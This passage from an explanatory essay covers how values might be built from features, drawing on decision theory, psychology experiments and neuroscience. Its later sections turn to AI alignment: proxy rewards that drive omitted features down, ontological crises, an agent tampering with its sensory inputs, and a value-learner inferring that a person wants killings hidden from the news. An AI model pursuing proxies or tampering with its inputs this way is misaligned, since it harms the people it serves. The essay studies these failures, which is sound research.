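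In Keeling's version of the additive model, each factor counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, multiplied by its weight. If both factors weigh 1, the total is 2 when both are present, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is. One factor should be enough in the gift case but not in the witness case, so the model gets the witness case wrong if a total of 0 is enough to act, and the gift case wrong if the total must be above 0.

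Other weights don't help. Suppose that the total has to be above 0. For either factor alone to be enough, we need both of these:

w1 − w2 > 0

w2 − w1 > 0

Adding them gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. A similar proof shows that no weights fit the witness case when a total of 0 is enough. Keeling also considers counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1. This works for the gift if the total must be above 0. But for the witness, each factor alone would need a weight of 0 or less, so the two together could never exceed 0. Replacing exact weights with ranges has the same problem.

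We could fit both cases by using a different threshold for each. If each factor weighs 10 when present and 0 when absent, a threshold of 15 fits the witness case and 5 fits the gift case. Keeling objects that we would have to explain why the thresholds differ without appealing to the verdicts we want. Keeling adds that nothing in ordinary deliberation seems to correspond to moving the threshold.

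This objection is less convincing when we add the values of outcomes. Someone choosing between options compares each with the best alternative, whose value acts as a threshold. If keeping the money is worth 5 to you, either reason for giving it away is enough, but if it is worth 15, you need both. Keeling would treat the money as a further reason and assumes that all such reasons balance out. That assumption doesn't easily fit Keeling's example of a shopper who should buy a plant only if it both needs little watering and flowers in summer, since the shopper presumably has other uses for the money.

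In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) defends addition against another objection. Jonathan Dancy argues that the image of a scale is misleading, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever we put next to it, whereas the weight of a reason depends on its context. For example, a promise is usually a reason to act, but perhaps not if somebody forced you to make it. The view that a reason's weight can vary with context is called *holism*.

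Tucker accepts holism but still adds up the weights of reasons. Each reason has a default weight, which the context can cancel, strengthen or weaken. We adjust the weights for context before adding them. We count only reasons that don't derive from other reasons, and we subtract any overlap. In Tucker's analogy, if we add the weights of the top 60 per cent and the bottom 60 per cent of a phone, we have to subtract the weight of the middle 20 per cent to get the weight of the whole phone.

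Suppose the reason to benefit Bert alone has a weight of 10, as does the reason to benefit Ernie alone, but the reason to benefit both has a weight of only 18. Addition seems to fail. Tucker replies that each benefit reduces the weight of the other to 9, so the weights still add up to 18.

The same method could answer Keeling. If honesty and justice have weight for the witness only when both are present, the witness needs both. If kindness and the promise each have weight on their own, either is enough for the gift.

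Dalia Drai objects that a defender of addition could escape every counterexample by adjusting the weights until the total comes out right. Tucker answers that the adjustments have to follow principles that work across many cases, and that scientists similarly infer what electrons are doing from things they can observe more directly. In Tucker's example, a man can save either his wife or two strangers. Tucker argues that the marriage strengthens the man's reason to save his wife rather than adding a separate reason, because he would act for her sake and wouldn't think of saving the marriage as a second aim.

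How well this answers Drai depends on whether we can state the principles before we know the totals. Two rules fit the case of Bert and Ernie. Each benefit might lose 1 for every other person who benefits, or it might drop to 9 if anyone else benefits. With three people, the first rule gives 3 × 8 = 24 and the second gives 3 × 9 = 27. We could test the rules by asking how strong the reason to benefit three people is, but splitting 18 into 9 + 9 doesn't tell us which answer to expect.

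## Do people in fact build the value of a thing from the values of its features?

We can often adjust the weights of reasons so that they add up, but this doesn't show whether anyone adds them. Psychologists have tried to find out with experiments. They often start from the decision analyst's weighted sum, which they call the "weighted additive rule". Goh and Stevens (2021) present this rule as a standard for choosing well, so it could be good advice even if nobody follows it.

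### Choices that go round in a circle

If people give each option a total and pick the higher one, their choices can't form a cycle, apart from occasional slips. But people may instead ignore a small difference in one attribute and decide by another, like the tenant who ignored differences of less than 3 decibels. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to use this shortcut to produce cycles.

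The options were five gambles, each shown on a card. The card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people had to judge the chances by eye.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

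Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to use the shortcut. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, picking a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. But the student chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the cycles were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on Tversky's test.

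In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36 in a similar way, chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent Tversky would expect from students with consistent but variable preferences. None of the students had noticed any cycles in their choices, and a few denied there were any and asked to see the record.

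People can also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options on one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the advantages. Suppose a tenant counts a difference in quiet as its square, because large differences matter much more to them than small ones, but counts a difference in light at face value.

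| Flat | Quiet | Light |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

B beats A by 1.5 to 1, and C beats B by the same score. But A beats C by 4 to 3, because the difference in quiet is now 2 and counts as 4, so the tenant's choices form a cycle. The tenant scores each feature and adds up what the differences between two flats count for, but no flat has a total value. Tversky proves that, with three or more features, this method is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. The method then gives the same choices as adding up a total for each option.

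The preferences that Schulz considers fundamental could be comparisons of this kind, between levels of a single feature.

### Were the cycles real?

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's evidence remained controversial because the statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

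A person's ranking may also change from one occasion to the next. Suppose the tenant ranks three flats A > B > C on one day, B > C > A on the next and C > A > B on the third, and then repeats the sequence. The tenant prefers A to B on two days out of three, B to C on two out of three, and C to A on two out of three. These majority preferences form a cycle, although the tenant's ranking is consistent on each day.

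The student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent. If the student's ranking changed between choices but was always consistent, it must have put a above c and c above e at least 30 per cent of the time, so the student should have chosen a over e at least that often. The student did so only 15 per cent of the time, or three times out of 20 instead of at least six, but with so few choices the gap could be chance.

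*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that there is no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences. The dispute continues in *Violations of transitive preference*, where Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) compare explanations in which a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another with explanations in which it can't.

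Tversky's interviews provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the statistics. One student reported choosing the higher prize when two gambles were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart, which matched the student's choices well. So at least some people seem to compare options feature by feature, whether or not this leads them into true cycles.

### Rejecting options one feature at a time

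In 1972, Tversky proposed another way of choosing without adding up feature values, called *elimination by aspects*. Each option is a set of "aspects", or features. The person picks one aspect, with a probability proportional to its weight, and rejects every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until only one option remains (Tversky, quoted in Kohli and Jedidi 2015).

Suppose the tenant's weights are 6 for quiet, 3 for light, 2 for a garden and 1 for a balcony, and the choice is between a quiet flat with a balcony and a light flat with a garden. The tenant takes the first flat if the aspect they pick is quiet or a balcony, which has probability 7/12. Someone who watched many such choices would find odds of 7 to 5 for the first flat, the same as the ratio of the two flats' total weights, even though the tenant never added the weights together.

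Elimination by aspects makes different predictions from a theory of totals when options share features. The lecture notes *Heuristic Choice Models* give the example of a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, each with a weight of 1,000. A person chooses each trip half the time, but always chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone. If choices depended only on the difference between totals, the person would also always choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome, because the two trips have the same total. In elimination by aspects, the probability of that choice is 1,001/2,001, just over a half.

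This is much like the case of the tenant choosing between a cottage and a city flat, where £10 off the cottage's rent didn't settle the choice. Chang would explain that case by saying the two are on a par, but elimination by aspects explains it without parity. The dollar settles the choice between Paris plus a dollar and plain Paris because it is the only difference between them. It hardly affects the choice between Paris plus a dollar and Rome because they differ in many other ways. On this theory single features have weights, but a feature's weight measures how likely it is to decide the choice.

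### Why weighted sums fit so well

Weighted sums predict people's judgements well, which may seem surprising if people often choose without totals. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, reviews studies that compared people's judgements with simple formulas using the same information. The numbers below are average correlations with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

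| What the judges estimated | Judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

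In the study of grades, 80 graduate students estimated the first-year grades of 90 others from ten pieces of information, such as test scores. A formula fitted to a judge's estimates predicted the grades better than the judge did. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried weights chosen at random, with only the direction of each one correct, and these did about as well as the fitted formulas or better. So a fitted formula's success is little evidence that the judge used its weights, though some researchers had concluded that such a formula captured the judge's policy without the judge's inconsistency.

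Dawes explains that quite different weights give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Paul Hoffman, who studied such formulas in 1960, called them "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgement without describing the mental process behind it.

Most of these studies tested how well people predict facts, not how they form likes and dislikes. But the study of ellipses shows why a good fit is weak evidence about any process. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and greyness, using a formula in which each property counts only when multiplied by another:

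Value = size × eccentricity + eccentricity × greyness + size × greyness

Simply adding the three properties with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with these values.

As a smaller example, suppose a tenant values nine flats by multiplying a score for quiet by a score for light, each from 1 to 3. The weighted sum that fits best is 2 × quiet + 2 × light − 4. The table gives the tenant's value for each flat, with the sum's estimate in brackets.

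| | Dark (1) | Medium (2) | Bright (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (1) | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| Some traffic (2) | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| Quiet (3) | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The sum is exactly right for five flats and off by 1 for the other four, and the correlation is 0.96. But the sum is badly wrong about the value of light, because it implies that going from dark to bright always adds 4, when the change adds 2 in a noisy flat and 6 in a quiet one.

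The tenant might not use scores for quiet and light. They could have memorized a value for each of the nine flats, or imagined living in each one and noticed how appealing it was. If they arrived at the same nine numbers, a sum of feature scores would fit them just as well. So a good fit is compatible with basic values that attach to single features, to combinations of features or to whole outcomes.

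We can learn more only from cases where the rules give different values. Adding the feature values gives 4 for both of the gambles that test for additive independence, but the tenant's own values give 5 for the gamble between the best and worst flats and 3 for the other. We would need to ask about a new flat to tell whether the tenant multiplies or has memorized the nine values.

### Do people have values ready before anyone asks?

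Few people would have a figure ready if a survey asked how much they would have paid last month to avoid feeling tired on one particular day. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade write that work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1991, and by several others, implies that people don't have preferences in the economists' sense. They suggest that people often have attitudes instead, a concept they borrow from social psychology.

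In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff proposes that people work out a specific value from more general basic values. For example, a person who is asked what a cleaner river is worth to them might start from how much they care about health, wildlife and money. This fits Pollock's view that people store a compact set of values and calculate the rest, but fits badly with the idea that they store a ranking of whole outcomes.

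Small changes in the wording of an unfamiliar question can greatly change people's answers. If people always combined the same feature values by the same rule, the wording should matter only if it changed their beliefs about the options. One explanation, from Dietrich and List's theory, is that a question makes only some features salient. People may also build values from features mainly when a question is new to them. Someone who has eaten the same breakfast for ten years may well have a stored value for the whole meal.

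### Features and totals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for signs of this construction in brain activity. In *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex* (2017), Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty scanned 23 people while they bid between $0 and $3 for each of 56 foods. A computer later picked one bid and a random price. If the bid was at least that price, the person bought the food at that price, so the best strategy was to bid what the food was worth to them.

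After the scan, the participants estimated how much of six nutrients each food contained. They didn't know this question was coming, so it couldn't have made them think about nutrients while bidding. Suzuki and colleagues compared all 64 subsets of the six nutrients. For each subset, they predicted the bid for one food from a weighted sum fitted to the other 55. Beliefs about fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins gave the best predictions. These beliefs also predicted bids better than the foods' actual nutrients did, and better than calories did.

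The scans focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Activity in its outer part carried information about all four nutrients and about the food's overall value. In the inner part, the researchers could detect the overall value but not the nutrients. Activity in the two parts also became more closely linked while people considered a food. Suzuki and colleagues infer that the inner part combines information about nutrients into a value, but leave open whether it does so by simple addition.

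These signals show how much fat a person thinks a food contains, not how much they value fat. A brain that registered the fat and then evaluated the food as a whole could produce the same signals. *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC* (Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel, 2013) reports that two other brain regions carry signals for the *values* of separate attributes, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex then integrates these signals. This comes closer to supporting the single-feature answer.

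A feature can have its own value in the brain without having a basic value. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* reviews evidence that the preference for fatty foods depends largely on how little friction they produce in the mouth. If so, people may value fat mainly for its texture. Pollock could add that they value the texture for how it makes them feel.

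In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) studied paintings, whose features are less obvious. Six people each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3 over four days in a scanner. The researchers predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of simple visual features, such as average hue and contrast, and four that were more abstract, such as whether a painting was dynamic or still. With separate weights for each person, the sum predicted all six people's ratings better than chance, as it had in the group's 2021 study of ratings without scans.

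Early visual areas mostly represented the simple features, and later areas increasingly represented the abstract ones. How much people liked a painting showed up most strongly in the medial prefrontal cortex, in the middle of the front of the brain. While people looked at a painting, activity there was correlated with activity in other regions that represented its features. Iigaya and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show which way the information flows.

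The researchers also tested a neural network that had learned to recognize objects and then to predict ratings. It predicted the ratings about as well as the weighted sum did, even though nobody gave it a list of features. The network isn't clearly an alternative to the sum, because the researchers could detect many of the same features inside it. But its success confirms that predicting ratings well doesn't show which rule people use.

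Iigaya and colleagues then added products of pairs of features to the sum, which improved its predictions of the ratings only modestly. Interactions could still matter a lot. The tenant's whole rule is to multiply quiet by light, yet adding that product to the sum would raise the correlation only from 0.96 to 1.

The strongest evidence in these studies is that the formulas also predict responses to new items. Suzuki and colleagues predicted bids for foods they had left out when fitting the weights. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that models trained on one film's visual features could predict how beautiful people found another film from moment to moment. So people's liking for something new depends on features it shares with other things, which a list of stored values for whole objects couldn't explain. But liking can depend on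 features even if the mind doesn't store a value for each one.

### Can people value a combination as such?

Studies of patients with brain damage can test whether a region is needed for a task, which scans of healthy people can't do. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested 12 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the inner orbitofrontal cortex. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 24 healthy people.

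The participants chose between artificial objects. In one condition, an object's value depended on its individual attributes. In the other, it depended on a combination of two attributes, much as the value of a balcony can depend on whether the flat is light. The patients with ventromedial damage did worse than the other participants only when value depended on the combination.

This suggests that people have at least two ways of evaluating things. Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021), in *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describe these as assessing the whole object and summing the values of its attributes. The results fit Pollock's database well, since it can hold separate entries for "light", "balcony" and "light with a balcony". The results also show that basic values for sets of features are psychologically possible. But the experimenters set the objects' values,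 so the results concern which values people can learn and use, not which are basic.

The results count against the idea that the ventromedial region adds up attribute values. If it did, damage to it should also have impaired choices that depended on individual attributes. Perhaps another region can do the adding, or perhaps the patients compared the objects one attribute at a time, as Tversky's students seem to have done, and so didn't need totals.

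Damage to this region can also change how much weight people give to some features but not others. When choosing which politicians to vote for, patients with this damage gave less weight than other people to how competent the candidates looked, but about as much to how attractive they were. The review *Under construction* concludes that such damage leads people to underweight specific, more complex attributes. This is easier to explain if the brain processes the features separately to some extent.

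Some earlier studies suggested that these patients also have cyclic preferences. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested this in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, using repeated choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's but were consistent with transitive preferences. Researchers can easily mistake changeable preferences for cyclic ones, as with Tversky's students.

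### Is it irrational to choose feature by feature?

Most of Tversky's students said that people's preferences should not form cycles. Tversky agreed that avoiding them is one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour. He gave the example of someone buying a car. The basic model costs $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each added cost seems small. The price reaches $2,593, and the buyer realizes they would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras.

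Yet Tversky doubted that choosing this way is always irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time is easier than working out the total value of each, and it usually leads to a choice close to the one the person would have made with more effort. The experiments used options designed to make the shortcut fail, which everyday options rarely do. A buyer who knows about the problem can also compare the final car with the basic one before paying.

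Dawes recommends explicitly adding up the values of the features when a decision matters. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the two sides in the public debate argued for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers which features mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The features were how well a bullet stopped an attacker, its risk of causing serious injury, and its risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally.

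The city adopted the bullet that scored highest. It was better at stopping attackers than the old bullet and less likely to injure people, so anyone who cared about these features would have preferred it, whatever weights they gave them. The equal weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and safety.

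## Can an artificial agent value features whose concepts it has to learn?

The Denver policymakers could say which features of a bullet mattered to them because they already knew what injuries and bystanders were. An artificial agent has such concepts only if its designers build them in or it learns them. For this reason, Pollock doubted that an agent in a complex environment could start out with values for features.

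An agent might need only a microphone and a decibel limit to value quiet. But to use a stored value for democracy, Pollock's extreme example, it must be able to think about democracy, which probably requires knowing a good deal about the world. Pollock doubts that the concepts "mother" and "father" are much simpler.

Designers could try to write the necessary knowledge into the agent in advance. Pollock thinks this is probably impractical, and points to the difficulties of Cyc, a project that has tried to build a model of the world in this way. He also thinks the agent would be *brittle*, meaning it couldn't function in a world that differed from its built-in model. For example, if the model defined an election as an event with paper ballots, the agent would not recognize one held on voting machines.

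Either the agent's stored values cover only very simple concepts, then, or the agent adds values as it learns about the world. Pollock chooses the second option, so he has to explain where the new values come from.

### Attaching values by conditioning

Pollock's explanation starts with responses that need no concepts, such as the effect of hunger on situation-liking. A designer could give a robot a similar response to a low battery. Conditioning then extends the response to beliefs. If the robot's battery usually recovers near a charging dock, the belief that a dock is near can come to raise its situation-liking too.

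Some responses to the outside world can also be built in if the concepts they use are simple enough. A field mouse can have an innate fear of a hawk's shadow, because the concept of a shape can be innate, but it probably can't have an innate fear of hawks. Pollock also makes an exception for concepts of the agent itself. An agent's structure stays the same in every environment, so building in a theory of that structure does not make the agent brittle. He suggests that this might help explain people's responses to property and revenge.

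Pollock says that an abstract concept like democracy can acquire value only through a long chain of causal connections that leads back to bodily states, such as a low battery. He admits that the mechanism is "a rather blunt instrument", and he leaves open how anyone could use it to design an agent with specific goals.

The designer controls the robot's response to its battery, but what the robot comes to like depends on what it encounters. If the only charging docks in town are in the town hall, the robot might come to like town halls, or officials, or marble floors. Psychologists study a similar process in people, which *Evaluative Conditioning* (Jones, Olson and Fazio, 2010) defines as a change in attitude to one thing that results merely from its occurring together with something the person already likes or dislikes. Co-occurrence alone doesn't distinguish the dock from the marble floor,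 because the robot encounters both whenever it charges.

A robot that also reasoned about causes could correct some of these mistakes by learning that marble doesn't charge batteries. Pollock expects artificial agents to need protection and teaching in their "intellectual infancy" while they learn such things, as children do. But the correction makes the value of democracy depend on how democracy affects the robot's situation-liking, so it would not help a designer who wanted the robot to value democracy in its own right.

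*Reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, offers a more precise version of this process. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, distinguishes a state's reward, its intrinsic desirability, from its value, the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Later rewards usually count for less. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. If the coffee brings a reward of 10 and each step of delay reduces its value by 10 per cent, a state one step away is worth 9 and a state two steps away is worth 8.1.

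The agent can learn these values by comparing successive predictions. In an example Haas borrows from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 90 per cent, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60 per cent. Without waiting for Saturday, the forecaster can conclude that Monday's figure was too high and give a lower one in similar weeks. Similarly, an agent can revise the value of a state as soon as it reaches the next one.

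In this framework only reward is basic, and the values of learned features derive from it. Haas points out that the source of reward is unclear in living things but not in machines, because the researcher designs it. The researcher can therefore reward any feature that a program can detect, not only the satisfaction of needs like hunger.

### Rewards as weighted sums

For many years, researchers often wrote rewards as weighted sums of features they had chosen by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward it is maximizing. When there were few possible states, their method used a table with a reward for each one. When there could be infinitely many, it used a weighted sum:

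Reward of a state = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

Pollock also recommends replacing a list of whole outcomes with a store of feature values, for a similar reason.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the weights. If every weight is 0, for instance, all states are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn from an expert's behaviour without finding the true weights. They were interested in tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades off speed, safety and so on, but easy to watch someone who drives well.

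Their method relies on a simple fact about sums. Suppose an expert averages 50 minutes an hour at a safe distance from other cars and changes lanes four times. If the agent's averages are the same, its total reward is the same as the expert's whatever the weights are:

50 × w1 + 4 × w2 = 50 × w1 + 4 × w2

So an agent that comes close to the expert's averages also comes close to the expert's performance, even if nobody discovers what the expert cares about most. But this holds only if the list includes every feature the expert cares about. If the expert also slows down near schools and no feature on the list records this, an agent can match every average and still speed past a school.

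Later researchers tried to reduce the dependence on hand-chosen lists of features. A supplement to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier method that learns a weighted sum of the given features and then builds additional features out of them. This method can add a missing combination, such as "fast and close to another car", but not a concept unrelated to the features it was given.

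### What happens to the features a designer leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving out a feature does great damage under certain conditions, because improving the features on the list uses up resources that the other features need. So an agent that ignores light could make a flat dark, even though it doesn't value darkness.

Suppose a program designs flats for our tenant, who now cares only about quiet and light and values a flat at the sum of the two. Thicker walls and smaller windows make a flat quieter but darker. Quiet and light draw on one budget of 16 units, and each further point of either costs twice as much as the one before:

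2^quiet + 2^light ≤ 16

The designer has told the program only about quiet. It starts from a bright, noisy flat and keeps making it quieter.

| Quiet | Light | Value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 3.98 | −2.00 | 1.98 |
| 4.00 | −10.00 | −6.00 |

The tenant benefits at first, but after the second row, each small gain in quiet is worth less to the tenant than the light lost for it. The program keeps trading light for quiet because quiet can always get a little closer to 4.

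The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every feature, and so does the use of a limited resource.
- The agent's score rises with every feature it includes but leaves out at least one that the person cares about.
- The agent pushes its score as high as it can go.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad for the person. More exactly, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.

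Given these assumptions, choose any level of utility, however low. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it. The proof is short:

1. Take all the possible states that are at least as good for the person as the chosen level. Since this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest score.
2. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted feature slightly and spend what this frees on a feature that counts towards its score.
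3. The new state has a higher score than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set.
4. An agent that pushes its score to the limit must therefore end up outside the set, where the person's utility is below the chosen level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee of harm fails without the condition on the set of states. If each added point of quiet removed exactly one point of light, for example, the tenant's total would stay the same however far the program went. The guarantee also depends on how low the omitted feature can go. If the darkest possible flat scored 2 for light, the program would stop at 3.58 for quiet and the tenant would have a total of 5.58, which is more than at the start. The result doesn't require the person's values to be additive, though, so it also covers a tenant for whom quiet and light are complements.

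The features that designers leave out are often hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement.

One remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted feature at its present level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. Another is to keep changing the score so that at each stage it includes the features that matter most per unit of the shared resource. For the bright, noisy flat, a unit spent on quiet is worth seven times as much as a unit spent on light, so a score for quiet alone is a good guide for a while. When light and quiet are both at 3, a unit spent on either is worth the same, and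 the designer should stop the program. This second remedy also requires an agent that wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to react.

Both remedies bring back the problem of concepts, because the program must be able to represent light in order to leave it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of features to protect is presumably large and unknown. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designers should expect such gaps in a reward even if their engineering is good. They compare a reward to a contract, which can't provide for everything that might happen. People fill the gaps in contracts partly by knowing what their community regards as wrong, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think artificial agents will have to do the same.

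### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent that learns its own concepts doesn't need a designer to list them, but the concepts may change after someone has attached values to them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

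The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, since these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent. Inputs are only a stand-in for that world, and the agent might tamper with them.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and use the old values. The translation can be uncertain, in which case the value of a new state is an average of old values, weighted by probability. To find a good translation, de Blanc compares the predictions of the two models:

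1. Start with a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would lead to.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what each model says the agent would observe.
5. Choose the pair of translations, one in each direction, that makes the total mismatch as small as possible.

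De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle place almost equally between two old places. The last column of the table illustrates the averaging with example values of 0, 10, 20 and 30 for the four old places.

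| New place | Matching old place | Value carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 30 |

The agent's actual goal was to stand at the right end, and after the translation it still was.

The method needs cardinal values, since it averages them. De Blanc says that it is ad hoc, works only for certain kinds of model, and takes too much computation for large models. The method also can't give value to a new distinction. Suppose a tenant's old model contains only "quiet", and the new one separates a silent street from a noisy street with good double glazing. If both translate into "quiet", they get the same value, although a tenant who learned of the difference might well care about it.

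An agent that values whole outcomes has this problem too. In de Blanc's examples, the values attach to complete states of the model, and a new model replaces the whole list of states. An agent that values features separately may have less to revise, because it has to reconsider only the features whose concepts have changed. For example, a tenant who learns something new about noise can keep valuing light as before.

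### Values for things nobody observes

Translation is also necessary when an artificial agent tries to act on a person's values, because the two have different models of the world. John Wentworth (2020) discusses this in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are *latent variables*, which a person infers from what they see and hear but never observes directly.

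Wentworth imagines a system that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks such a world lower only when they notice mass graves, perhaps in a picture of a news broadcast. The system may infer that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

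Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They can't work out all the consequences of an action, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do also fails for some values. Someone can care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect, and none of their choices will show it. The woman who wanted her letters burned after her death had a value of this kind, since she could never find out whether they were burned.

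People want these things to be true, not just to seem true. But a value can concern something that doesn't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what a system that serves them should do. Wentworth's problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. If the system adopts the person's model, it also adopts that model's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, that model may not contain anything the person's values are about.

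Wentworth thinks there is hope for some concepts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern. "Quiet" is probably similar. A reader replied to Wentworth that there may be no general method to impose from outside for cases like ghosts. People often discover that something they valued was never real, and they have views about how to respond. The reader proposed that the system should learn how people would want it to handle such cases.

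### Language models and the intended feature

When Pollock wrote, a designer who wanted an agent to have the concept of democracy had to write it in by hand or wait for the agent to learn it from experience. Large language models now learn such concepts from text, without anyone writing a definition. They can explain how a democracy differs from a dictatorship that holds elections and apply the distinction to an invented country, and their concept of democracy is not tied to details such as paper ballots. This largely removes the half of Pollock's problem that concerned concepts.

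He assumed that an agent's responses to complex concepts must either be built in, which requires the agent to have the concepts from the start, or develop from something like hunger. A language model can acquire them in a third way, which he didn't consider. It first learns concepts by predicting text. Its developers can then reward it for responses that involve those concepts, so its response to democracy, for example, doesn't have to be built up by conditioning from its response to a low battery.

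But the reward has to attach to the intended concept and not to something that merely accompanies it. Suppose developers train an agent to choose flats and reward it with 1 for a quiet flat and 0 for a noisy one. In the training examples, every quiet flat is on an upper floor and every noisy one is on the ground floor. The agent has both concepts. Several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, but they disagree about a quiet flat on the ground floor:

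| Weight of "quiet" | Weight of "upper floor" | Fits the training examples? | Score of a quiet ground-floor flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |

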